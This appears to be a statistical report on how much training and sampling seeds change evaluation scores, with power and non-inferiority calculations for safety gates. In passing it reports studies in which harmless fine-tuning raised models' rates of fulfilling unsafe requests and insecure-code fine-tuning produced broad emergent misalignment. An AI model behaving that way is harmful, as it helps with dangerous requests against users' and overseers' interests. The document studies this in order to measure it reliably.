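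The standard deviation of 3.44 points includes variation from both kinds of seed, but a team that fine-tunes a fixed base model needs only the part from the safety-training seed. That part is 19/(32 + 19), or 37 percent, of the variance between models with the same data, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.37 × 3.44²), or about 2.1 points. Each base model has only two safety-training seeds, but the estimate uses pairs from 75 base models. It is still approximate, because the percentages come from rates corrected for the automatic judge's errors, while the 3.44 points come from uncorrected rates. The correction is large, since an audit lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8 to 27.8 percent.

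In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues studied models that become less safe after harmless fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data) and measured its harmfulness score, which is the share of 440 unsafe requests that it fulfilled. The scores differed most between seeds for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where they ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

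That 9-point range probably overstates the usual effect of the training seed, partly because it was the widest among at least 20 settings (two models, two datasets and five epochs). Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so if the range were typical, the standard deviation would be 3.9 points. If all 20 settings had the same spread, the widest range would typically be about 4 standard deviations, which lowers the estimate to 2.2 points. The tests also seem to have used temperature 0.7, where the model picks its words partly at random. With 440 prompts, that randomness alone could add a standard deviation of up to √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or 2.0 points. Scores still differed between training seeds at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness.

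Fine-tuning consistently raised harmfulness substantially above the base model's level, for both models and both datasets. Smaller effects depended more on the seed. Llama's average harmfulness was higher at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges over five seeds overlapped so much that a team with one run could have concluded the opposite. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend several runs whenever a study claims that one model or safeguard is safer than another.

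### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for it in 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. The separate checkpoint results for each seed suggest that the seed changed training as well as the sampled answers. Each model completed 240 neutral prompts three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein then measured the gap in average score between the secure and insecure versions.

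The gap was statistically significant with both seeds in two models, with only one seed in three models, and with neither in the remaining seven. For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the paper lists four models that became less truthful with both seeds and five that did so with only one. A team that had trained with only one seed could easily have missed the effect or taken it for a reliable property of the model.

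These counts don't measure the seed variance, though, because a weak test produces the same pattern. Suppose the seeds made no difference and the test had 60 percent power. It would find the effect with both seeds 36 percent of the time and with exactly one 48 percent of the time. Of the models that showed the effect at least once, 57 percent (48/84) would show it only once. The observed shares were three of five (60 percent) and five of nine (56 percent).

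The gaps themselves are more informative. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest effect, with gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 points on the ten-point scale for its two seeds. The gaps were 1.02 and 1.21 for Qwen3-235B, and 0.99 and 2.06 for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama's 0.99 was not significant while Qwen's 1.02 was, so whether a model counts as "consistent" depends partly on the cutoff. The size of the effect seems to vary by seed, but some of the difference comes from sampling the answers, and two seeds per model are too few to tell how much.

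Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training before the misalignment appears, but the seed also affected when it appeared. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, when the model had learned 97 and 75 percent of the coding task, respectively. A stopping point chosen on one run may therefore be too late for another. When they fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became significantly misaligned, so a single run would have been enough to notice the effect.

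### Repeating only the sampling

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured variation between sampling seeds in four existing models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, without training any. Each model received 876 harmful requests, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The flip rate, which is the share of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds, averaged 7.8 percent over the four models at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1.

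Results can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, because rounding on the GPU can change which word that is. The judge can also score the same answer differently. Of the 81 requests that flipped for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, at least nine had received five identical answers, so only the judge's verdict had changed.

The overall score can be quite stable even with a flip rate of 19.4 percent, when the same request may be refused one time and complied with the next. At temperature 1, an average of 5.8 percent of the answers to a request differed from its most common label. With five answers per request, the chance that two of them differ is at most twice that, or 11.6 percent. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is half the chance that two draws differ, here at most 0.058. Averaged over 876 requests, this gives the overall score a standard deviation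 of at most √(0.058/876), or 0.8 points.

Flips were also more common for some kinds of request than others. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers, over all temperatures and seeds, had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89 percent were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. He sorted the requests by keyword and the self-harm group is small, but the difference suggests that models' answers vary most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

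The way a team samples answers can reverse a comparison on a small test. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and tested it on AIME-24, a set of competition maths problems. When both models chose the most likely word at each step, the trained model beat its base by 16.7 points. When both wrote out their reasoning first, the trained model scored 23.6 points lower than its base on average over four seeds. These were evaluation seeds, not training seeds, because the checkpoint was the same throughout. Verma attributes the reversal mainly to the change in answering mode.

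### Whether safety scores vary more

The measurements do not show that safety scores generally vary more between seeds than capability scores do. The variation in safety scores, about 2 to 4 points, is well above RoBERTa's 0.06 to 0.89 on the four steadiest GLUE tasks but well below its 13 to 17 on the least steady SuperGLUE tasks.

Even the contrast with the steady GLUE tasks depends on the scale, because an accuracy of 96 percent has less room to vary than a rate near 50 percent. To make the two more comparable, the standard deviation can be roughly converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by dividing it by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. For the safety-training seed in the study by Chang and colleagues, this gives 0.021/(0.528 × 0.472) = 0.08. For RoBERTa on SST-2, it gives 0.0055/(0.956 × 0.044) = 0.13. The safety score varied almost four times as much in percentage points, but less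 in log-odds. These figures therefore don't support the claim that safety behaviour is inherently less stable, though a team whose release limit is set in percentage points still has to plan in points.

How much a score varies between seeds may depend more on whether training targeted the behaviour than on whether the score measures safety or capability. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues scored almost alike on the usual test but very differently on sentences with subject and object swapped. Both tests measure capability, but the training data rewarded success only on the first. Safety is often untargeted too, because a team fine-tunes a model for maths or instruction following and then checks whether it still refuses dangerous requests. That would explain why safety scores sometimes look less stable. None of these studies tests the idea directly, which would require comparing the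 spread of targeted and untargeted behaviours on the same runs.

Comparisons based on a few seeds are uncertain because so few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Bui and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that five to ten seeds are enough to estimate the variance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate with ten seeds, from 0.60 to 2.87 times with five, and from 0.45 to 32 times with two. An estimate of 2 points from five runs is therefore compatible with a true standard deviation between 1.2 and 5.7 points. The uncertainty is greater if a few runs fail outright, as some of RoBERTa's probably did.

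Evidence on large models is also limited. The studies with five or more training seeds used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the study that reached 671 billion used two seeds. The late convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues observed in larger models might mean that scores vary less between seeds as models grow. In the emergent-misalignment results, however, one of the two largest models had the largest difference between seeds, though it also had the largest effect.

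The table lists the main measurements, with SD for standard deviation.

| Source | Model and training | Test | Seeds | What the seed changed | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, all weights trained | Six GLUE tasks | 10 | Training | SD 0.06 to 1.48 points |
| Bui and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, all weights trained | Six SuperGLUE tasks | 10 | Training | SD 2.77 to 16.83 points |
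| Bui and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | The same twelve tasks | 10 | Training | SD 0.09 to 5.17 points |
| McCoy and colleagues | BERT, sentence inference | Usual test; swapped sentences | 100 | Training | 83.6 to 84.8%; 0 to 66.2% |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek reasoning model, LoRA | 1,000 questions | 3 | Training | 68.7 to 76.4% |
| Chang and colleagues | 1B models, 25 pretraining datasets, same safety training | Non-refusal on 3,212 prompts | 3 pretraining × 2 safety training | Training | SD 3.44 points; about 2.1 for the safety-training seed alone (calculated) |
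| Fraser and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, four epochs on Dolly | 440 unsafe requests | 5 | Training, apparently with random sampling of answers | Harmfulness 0.73 to 0.82 (widest case) |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 models of 4B to 671B, insecure code | 240 prompts, three answers each | 2 | Apparently training, plus sampling | Significant with both seeds in 2 models, with one seed in 3 |
| Larsen | Four finished models of 7B to 12B | 876 harmful requests | 5 per temperature | Sampling only | Label changed for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0, 19.4% at temperature 1 |
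| Verma | One 14B checkpoint after reinforcement learning | AIME-24, compared with its base model | 4 in reasoning mode | Sampling only | +16.7 points without reasoning first, −23.6 with it (answering mode also changed) |

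## How many seeds it takes to show an improvement

When scores vary by several points between seeds, the averages of a few runs can easily differ by chance by more than the gain a team hopes to find. A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to tell a real gain from chance. Knopov and Shvai note that Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer published such calculations for deep reinforcement learning in 2018. Verma applies the same formula to language models and calls the result a variance budget.

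### Deriving the number of runs

Suppose a team trains n independent runs of each recipe, and the scores of both recipes have standard deviation σ. Each average has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has standard error σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test with a 5 percent error rate, the difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the recipes are equally good, the candidate will still look significantly better 2.5 percent of the time.

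If the candidate is really better by Δ, the observed differences vary around Δ instead of zero. For the test to detect the gain 80 percent of the time, Δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. That gives Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

n = 2σ²(z for the error rate + z for power)² / Δ²

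The z values are 1.96 for the error rate and 0.84 for power. The formula gives n, the number of runs per recipe, so the whole comparison takes 2n runs. If test noise is not negligible, σ² + v replaces σ².

Δ is the smallest true gain the team wants to be able to detect. The team should base it on what a gain is worth, for instance the smallest gain that would justify switching models, and not on the difference it has just observed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), a study of power in language-processing research, advises against calculating power from the outcome of the same experiment.

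If σ is 5 points, Verma's planning value, detecting a 5-point gain takes 2 × 25 × 7.85 / 25 = 15.7 runs, rounded up to 16. Detecting a gain half that size takes four times as many runs.

| True gain (points) | Runs of each recipe | With small-sample correction | Pairs of runs, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 17 | 10 |
| 3 | 44 | 45 | 24 |
| 2 | 99 | 100 | 51 |

The third column corrects for treating σ as known. In practice, the team estimates σ from the same runs and uses a t-test, which has a larger multiplier when there are few runs. The correction adds 1.96²/4, or about one run per recipe.

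The last column applies when the team pairs runs by seed and the scores within a pair have correlation r. The differences have variance 2σ²(1 − r), so the number of pairs is n = 2σ²(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ². The small-sample correction adds about two pairs instead of one. A correlation of 0.5 is close to the 0.48 that Knopov and Shvai measured for BERT models with a shared base.

Other choices affect the number of runs less than Δ and σ do. Raising the power from 80 to 90 percent requires about a third more runs. A one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, requires about a fifth fewer, but it raises the chance of promoting a candidate that is only as good as the current model from 2.5 to 5 percent.

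The number of runs depends only on the ratio of σ to Δ, so it can differ widely between two tests of the same model. For 25 BERT models, Knopov and Shvai report standard deviations of 0.49 points on a sentiment test and 6.1 points on RTE. Detecting a one-point gain would take 5 runs of each recipe on the sentiment test and 584 on RTE.

### What a handful of runs can detect

Most comparisons use far fewer runs than this. According to Verma, researchers usually report reinforcement-learning results from one or three seeds. Fraser and colleagues used five in their safety study. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten for computing experiments in general and considers thirty comfortable. The table shows what a two-sided t-test at the 5 percent level can detect with these numbers of runs. It includes 18 because that is just above the 17 needed to detect a gain of σ.

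| Runs of each recipe | Smallest gain detected with 80% power | The same in points, if σ = 5 | Chance of detecting a true 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.07σ | 15.4 | 16% |
| 5 | 2.02σ | 10.1 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.32σ | 6.6 | 56% |
| 18 | 0.96σ | 4.8 | 83% |
| 30 | 0.74σ | 3.7 | 97% |

Verma's guidance on 5-point gains is inconsistent. He has a table that rates claims by the number of seeds behind them, and in its caption he writes that a 5-point gain is defensible at three seeds. In the table itself, he rates that case only as suggestive and first calls a 5-point gain defensible at sixteen seeds. The formula also gives sixteen. With three runs of each recipe, the test would miss a real 5-point gain about five times in six.

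Some tests can't give a significant result with only three pairs of runs. The sign test counts the pairs in which the candidate scores higher than the incumbent. If the recipes are equally good, the candidate has a 1/2 chance of scoring higher in each pair, so it scores higher in all three with probability 1/8 and lower in all three with probability 1/8. The two-sided p-value is therefore at least 0.25, however large the differences are. The lowest possible p-value is 0.125 with four pairs, 0.063 with five and 0.031 with six, so significance at the 5 percent level requires at least six pairs.

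Unpaired runs have a similar limit. Three runs of each recipe can rank in 20 equally likely orders, and in two of them every run of one recipe beats every run of the other. The lowest possible p-value from a two-sided rank test is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs of each recipe, it is 2/70, or 0.029.

Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, acknowledge this limit for their own four matched seeds. They trained an object detector on photographs of people throwing away rubbish and tested whether artificial images helped. Adding hands to some of the artificial images raised the score by 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale, with an interval from −0.063 to 0.199, and they concluded they had no reliable evidence of an effect. They could detect a larger effect with four seeds, though. Adding objects pasted onto new backgrounds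 lowered the average score from 0.691 to 0.560, and the two intervals did not overlap.

A t-test can reach significance with three pairs because it uses the size of the differences and assumes that they follow a normal distribution. With so few pairs, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96. Suppose the candidate wins three pairs by 2, 5 and 8 points. The average gain is 5 and the standard deviation of the differences is 3, so the interval is 5 ± 4.30 × 3/√3, or from −2.5 to 12.5. If the gains were 4, 5 and 6 points, the average would be the same, but the interval would run from 2.5 to 7.5 and exclude zero. The result differs only because of the standard deviation, which is estimated from three numbers.

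Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Card and colleagues note that significant findings from low-power experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes have the wrong sign. With a true gain of 2 points, a σ of 5 and three runs of each recipe, the standard error is 4.1 points. Even if the team knew σ exactly, a difference would have to exceed 8 points to be significant, so every significant gain would be at least four times the true gain. The candidate would look significantly better 7.1 percent of the time and significantly worse 0.7 percent of the time, so about one significant result in eleven would have the wrong sign.

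Card and colleagues studied the size of test sets rather than the number of training runs, and found that many test sets were also too small. On MRPC, which has 1,725 test items, they estimated that a model had to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points for the comparison to have 80 percent power. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points on that test. A team can therefore train enough runs and still have too few test items to show that a gain extends beyond its test set.

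### When σ comes from a pilot

The formula requires a value for σ before the comparison starts. Teams usually estimate it from a pilot, a small set of runs trained to measure the spread. Even if the scores follow a normal distribution, three pilot runs give a 95 percent interval for σ from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. The number of runs needed is proportional to σ², so its interval is about 0.27 to 40 times the calculated value. If the estimated σ and the gain to be detected are both 5 points, the formula gives 16 runs, but the interval extends from 5 to 620.

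Five pilot runs of each recipe make the range much narrower. If both recipes have the same spread, the team can pool the two sample variances, which gives eight degrees of freedom. The same calculation then gives between 8 and 58 runs. If the spreads differ, the formula uses the sum of the two variances instead of 2σ².

Knopov and Shvai tested how well planning from a pilot works, using a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers trained with the same settings but different seeds. In each of 5,000 trials, they drew five pilot runs for each of two groups, calculated the number of runs needed from the pooled standard deviation, and drew that many fresh runs for the actual test. They used an equivalence test to check whether two recipes differ by less than a margin, but the formula for the number of runs uses σ² in the same way.

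The plans based on pilots were meant to give 80 percent power, but they gave 66 percent with a margin of 1.73 points and 60 percent with a margin of 1 point. Two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. The median plan had 9 runs per group when 12 were needed for the larger margin, and 24 when 33 were needed for the smaller one.

One reason is that a variance estimated from few runs is more often too low than too high. When Knopov and Shvai replaced the real scores with normally distributed ones, the power was still only 72 and 69 percent. The other reason is that a small share of the real classifiers had trained badly and scored much lower than the rest. With ten pilot runs, there is a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that none uses a seed from the worst 5 percent, in which case the recipe looks steadier than it is.

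Planning with an upper bound for σ instead of the estimate largely fixed the problem. Knopov and Shvai used the upper 80 percent confidence bound, which with eight degrees of freedom is 1.32 times the estimate. Power rose to 80 and 78 percent. The average number of runs, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50 at the wider margin and from 77 to 121 at the narrower one. Because of the badly trained models, the bound was above the true σ in only 61 percent of pilots, not 80. The exact percentages apply only to this collection of small networks, but planning too few runs should be a common problem, since it also occurred with normally distributed scores.

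If a ten-run pilot estimates the standard deviation at 5 points and the gain to detect is also 5 points, planning with the upper bound instead of the estimate raises the number of runs of each recipe from 16 to 28. With a three-run pilot, the bound is 2.12 times the estimate, and the number rises to 71. The seven extra pilot runs therefore save 43 runs of each recipe. It is simplest to leave the pilot runs out of the final test. Reusing them, or adding runs after seeing results, changes the error rate unless the decision rule accounts for it in advance.

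If some runs fail outright, the scores are far from normal and the formula may be very inaccurate. Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, and their method also works for training runs. The team specifies a plausible distribution of scores for each recipe, including the share of failed runs, then draws n scores from each and applies the planned test. It repeats the draw and the test several thousand times. The power is the share of repetitions in which the test favours the candidate.

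### Reducing the spread instead of adding runs

A team can also lower σ. Because the formula contains σ², halving the spread has the same effect as quadrupling the runs. In Verma's experiments, the smaller spread with 4-bit weights cut the runs needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7, though the saving is uncertain because both standard deviations are estimates. A gain measured in 4-bit training also may not carry over to the 16-bit recipe that the team wants to use.

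Better measurement reduces only the test-noise part of the spread, which can be the larger part on a small test. Suppose the true scores of a recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each run answers 100 fresh questions and gets about half right. The test noise then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points, so the total variance is 9 + 25 = 34 squared points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 23 runs of each recipe. With 1,000 questions, the total variance falls to 11.5 and the number of runs of each recipe to 9. Adding more questions would reduce that number by at most two.

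Some of the spread may come from conditions unrelated to the recipe, such as hardware or library versions. Krishnamachari recommends blocking, which means grouping runs that share such a condition and including both recipes in every group. If the team trains two runs of each recipe on each machine and compares them within machines, differences between machines cancel. If it trains the incumbent on one machine and the candidate on another, no number of seeds can separate the effect of the recipe from that of the machine.

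A team can reduce the number of new runs it needs by reusing old runs of the incumbent, but the comparison is fair only if the software, the test and the scoring have stayed the same. With n₁ runs of one model and n₂ of the other, the variance of the difference between their means is σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If the incumbent already has 30 runs and σ is 5 points, showing a 5-point gain takes about 11 new runs of the candidate, instead of 16 runs of each model.

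Failed runs inflate σ more than anything else, as they probably did in RoBERTa's RTE results. A team can add a rule to the recipe that restarts any run whose training loss has not fallen by a preset step. Each run then includes its restarts, and scores vary only as much as those of successful runs. The rule has to apply to both recipes, and the team should count the restarts in the compute each recipe uses. Discarding bad runs after seeing their test scores would bias the comparison.

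### The case for choosing the higher average

Some statisticians and economists would object that a significance test is the wrong tool for this decision. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) makes this argument about marketing experiments. In its opening example, a company sends two versions of an email to 8,910 customers each, then sends the more successful version to the rest of a list of 59,404. The company has to choose a version even if the difference is not significant, and in that case the test doesn't settle which one to send.

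Feit and Berman point out that a significance test protects mainly against declaring a difference where none exists. If switching costs nothing, that mistake is harmless, because two equally good emails earn the same. If one version is better, the test will usually find it when the difference is large, and a wrong choice loses little money when the difference is small. With equal numbers in both groups and no prior reason to favour either version, choosing the one with the higher average result earns the most on average, whether or not the difference is significant.

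Their formula for a wrong choice also applies to training runs. The recipe with the higher true score also has the higher observed average with probability Φ(Δ/(σ√(2/n))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true gain of 2 points and a σ of 5, the table compares this probability with the chance that a two-sided t-test detects the gain.

| Runs of each recipe | Better recipe has the higher average | Test finds it significantly better |
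|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | no test possible |
| 3 | 69% | 6% |
| 16 | 87% | 19% |
| 99 | over 99% | 80% |

Suppose half of all candidates are 2 points better than the incumbent and half are 2 points worse. With three runs of each recipe, choosing the one with the higher average gains 0.38 points per decision compared with never switching. Switching only after a significant result gains 0.05 points, so a team that requires significance with three runs gives up most of the available improvement.

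The usual threshold also treats a wrong promotion as much worse than a wrong rejection. If the team had no prior reason to favour either recipe, a result just at the two-sided 5 percent cutoff would leave about a 97.5 percent probability that the candidate is better. Assuming each kind of mistake does a fixed amount of harm, refusing to promote below that point makes sense only if a wrong promotion is at least 39 times as harmful as a wrong rejection (0.975/0.025). Few teams would accept that ratio for an ordinary capability gain.

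Companies have also started to judge decision rules by their total returns over many decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a way to estimate these returns and applies it to 123 past experiments at Netflix. A new rule increased the estimated total returns by 33 percent, and Netflix adopted it. A team with a long record of model promotions could evaluate its own threshold in the same way, though few teams have run close to 123 comparisons with several seeds each.

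This reasoning fits promotion well when a team must choose between two new recipes, such as two data mixtures for its next internal model. Neither is in use, both cost the same to adopt, and the team can change its mind later. If both have passed their safety checks, choosing the one with the higher average is sensible even with two or three runs of each. Doing 99 runs to settle a 2-point difference would cost more than the difference is worth.

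Replacing a model already in use is different, because switching has a cost. If a gain has to exceed 2 points to pay for the switch, an expected gain of 1 point is a reason to keep the incumbent. The team may also know from experience that most changes don't help. Suppose its past candidates were 1 point worse than the incumbent on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs of each recipe and a σ of 5, the observed difference has a variance of 2 × 25/3 = 16.7, and the best estimate of the true difference combines it with past experience, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

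(observed difference/16.7 − 1/4) / (1/16.7 + 1/4)

This is positive only if the observed gain exceeds 16.7/4 = 4.2 points. So even a team that only wants the best expected result, and loses nothing by switching, should keep the incumbent after a 3-point gain. The case for choosing the higher average depended on the candidate being as likely to be better as worse.

A mistake in one direction can also do more harm than a mistake in the other. *Post-Experiment Decisions* (He, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studies companies that try a change in a few shops, decide whether to introduce it everywhere, and then adjust stock or prices to the estimated effect. It finds that a company should be more cautious when a bad outcome costs more than an equally large good one earns, and bolder in the opposite case. The method raises or lowers the estimated effect by an amount fixed in advance and then applies the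 ordinary decision rule. The adjustment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so it matters most when the experiment is small. For capability scores, such an adjustment can replace the significance threshold. It is harder to apply to safety, where a team can rarely put a credible number on the harm from the worst failures.

Picking the data mixture with the higher average after three runs is a reasonable bet. But before a team records that the new data improve reasoning, it should complete the number of runs that the power formula gives, because other people will build on that claim.

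## How many seeds it takes to show that safety has not got worse

In this invented example, a team trains the incumbent recipe and a candidate three times each and measures how often each run gives a harmful answer. The incumbent's rates are 4, 6 and 8 percent, and the candidate's are 6, 8 and 10 percent. The candidate's average is 2 points higher, but a t-test gives p = 0.29, so the team reports "no significant difference" and promotes the candidate. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to 6.5 points, so the candidate may be safer than the incumbent, or it may give harmful answers about twice as often.

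The standard deviation across seeds here is 2 points. If the candidate's true rate is 2 points higher, a comparison with three runs of each recipe will miss the increase 84 percent of the time, and the candidate will pass. With 18 runs of each, it would pass about 17 percent of the time. If a team treats failure to detect an increase as evidence of no harm, a worse candidate is therefore more likely to pass when the team runs fewer seeds.

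### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test assumes that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the candidate passes only if the data rule this out. Let d be the candidate's true rate of harmful answers minus the incumbent's, and let δ be the margin, the largest increase the team has declared too small to matter. The null hypothesis is d ≥ δ. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the two rates differ by at least δ in either direction.

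Drug regulators use both tests to compare new treatments with existing ones. The US regulator, in the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), and its European counterpart, in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which is still a draft, explain them with confidence intervals. For a rate of harmful answers, the rules are:

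- Non-inferiority: the upper end of the interval for d is below δ.
- Equivalence: the whole interval for d lies between −δ and δ.

Knopov and Shvai use a 90 percent interval, which leaves out 5 percent on each side, so a candidate whose true increase equals the margin passes at most about 5 percent of the time. Both regulators normally require a 95 percent interval, which lowers that error rate to 2.5 percent. The calculations below use the 90 percent interval.

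The table applies the rules to five invented results with a margin of 1 point. The fourth is the three-run comparison from the opening.

| 90% interval for the increase in harmful answers (points) | Excludes zero | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to 0.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −1.5 to 5.5 | No | No | No |
| 1.5 to 3.5 | Yes | No | No |

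In the second row, the candidate is demonstrably worse but still passes, because the increase is smaller than the margin. Knopov and Shvai found a similar difference between two learning rates for BERT on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy differed by 0.40 points, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.52, so the difference was clearly real, but the two settings were equivalent within 1 point.

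The candidate in the third row fails the equivalence test because it is safer than the incumbent. A safety gate should therefore normally use a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test suits a change that should have no effect, such as moving training to new hardware, where even a large drop in harmful answers would mean that something had gone wrong.

The closest medical counterpart to a safety gate is the European Medicines Agency's "non-inferior safety", which means showing that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The FDA's guidance covers only effectiveness.

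### How many runs the two tests need

Suppose the two recipes are equally safe, and the team trains n runs of each. If the observed rates have standard deviation σ, including any test noise, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). The candidate passes the non-inferiority test when the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors below δ. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, δ has to equal 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

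n = 2σ²(1.645 + 0.84)² / δ²

In an equivalence test, the observed difference can be too high or too low. To keep the total failure rate at 20 percent, each side can contribute only 10 percent, so 1.28 replaces 0.84:

n = 2σ²(1.645 + 1.28)² / δ²

With σ = 0.008 and δ = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas give 7.9 runs of each recipe for non-inferiority and 10.96 for equivalence, which round up to 8 and 11. Correcting for the estimation of σ from the same runs raises these to 9 and 12. With the regulators' 95 percent interval, the numbers before this correction would be 11 and 14.

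A spread of 0.008 is small for a safety score. The estimates for safety scores in the earlier section on spread were roughly 2 to 4 points, and a 1-point margin then takes far more runs:

| Standard deviation (points) | Margin (points) | Runs of each recipe, non-inferiority | Runs of each recipe, equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 69 |
| 4 | 1 | 198 | 275 |

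These numbers assume that the recipes are equally safe. If the candidate is worse by d, δ − d replaces δ in the non-inferiority formula. A candidate that is worse by half the margin needs four times as many runs, or 32 instead of 8 in the first row. One that is safer by half the margin needs only 4 by the formula. However, Knopov and Shvai advise at least 5 because their approximation is unreliable below that. If the candidate is worse by more than the margin, extra runs only make its rejection more certain.

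### A comparison that could hardly have succeeded

Knopov and Shvai developed their method after Knopov ran into this problem in an earlier study. He had compared two ways of training joint energy-based models, which are image classifiers that also estimate how typical an image is of their training data. He trained two models with each method and measured how well they recognised images from five other collections as unfamiliar, using average AUROC. The standard method scored 0.6998 and 0.7047, and a modified one scored 0.7003 and 0.7155.

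The two averages differed by 0.0056. The equivalence margin was 0.01, because a smaller gain would not have justified the modified method's extra complexity. The equivalence test gave p = 0.33, with a 90 percent interval from −0.032 to 0.043. To show equivalence, the interval had to fit between −0.01 and 0.01, but it was almost four times as wide as that range. The results were compatible with equivalence and with a relevant difference in either direction.

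Even two identical methods would almost certainly have failed. With two runs each and a pooled standard deviation of 0.008, the standard error is 0.008. The multiplier for two degrees of freedom is 2.92, so the interval typically extends 0.023 on either side of the observed difference, more than twice the margin. The methods could pass only if the runs fell unusually close together. When Knopov and Shvai simulated the experiment with no true difference, the methods passed in about 3 percent of trials.

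An 80 percent chance of showing equivalence would have required 12 runs of each method. A margin of 0.005 would have raised this to 45, and a margin of 0.02 would have lowered it to the minimum of five. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, 12 runs of each would show equivalence only 36 percent of the time, and an 80 percent chance would require about 42.

The figure of 12 is also very uncertain, because the standard deviation of 0.008 comes from only four runs. The approximate 95 percent interval for the number of runs needed is 4 to 3,542. If both methods have the same true spread, the upper end falls to about 430. That interval is still too wide to set a budget, so the first step would have been a larger pilot.

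The test can succeed with more runs. Knopov and Shvai also compared two optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, on small image classifiers. Ten pairs of runs showed that the optimisers were equivalent within 1 point, but only 3 percent of the possible sets of three pairs from those ten would have shown this.

### Justifying the margin by its consequences

Since the number of runs needed is proportional to 1/δ², the easiest way to pass is to widen the margin δ. The result can depend heavily on that choice. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares designs for a router, the part of a language model that chooses which of several subnetworks handles each piece of text. Five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03.

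A team therefore has to justify its margin without reference to how many runs it can do. Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change the practical decision. For a harmful-answer rate, a team can set the margin from the number of additional harmful answers it would accept. Suppose users send 200,000 requests a month like those in the safety test. A margin of 1 percentage point would allow 2,000 more harmful answers a month. If the team considers what those answers could lead to and decides to accept at most 500, the margin is 0.25 points. With a seed standard deviation of 2 points, a non-inferiority test would then need nearly 800 runs of each recipe.

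Few teams could train that many seeds. The European Medicines Agency says that a company in this position should acknowledge that it cannot show what the standard requires, rather than pick an arbitrary margin that it can meet. A model team would likewise record that it has not shown the recipe to be as safe, and look for other evidence, such as a direct test of the weights it plans to ship.

Regulators do not always hold to this principle. According to the FDA, large trials of heart drugs rarely require a new drug to keep more than half of the existing drug's benefit, even where a stricter margin would be reasonable, because it would require too many patients. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* also suggests that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials.

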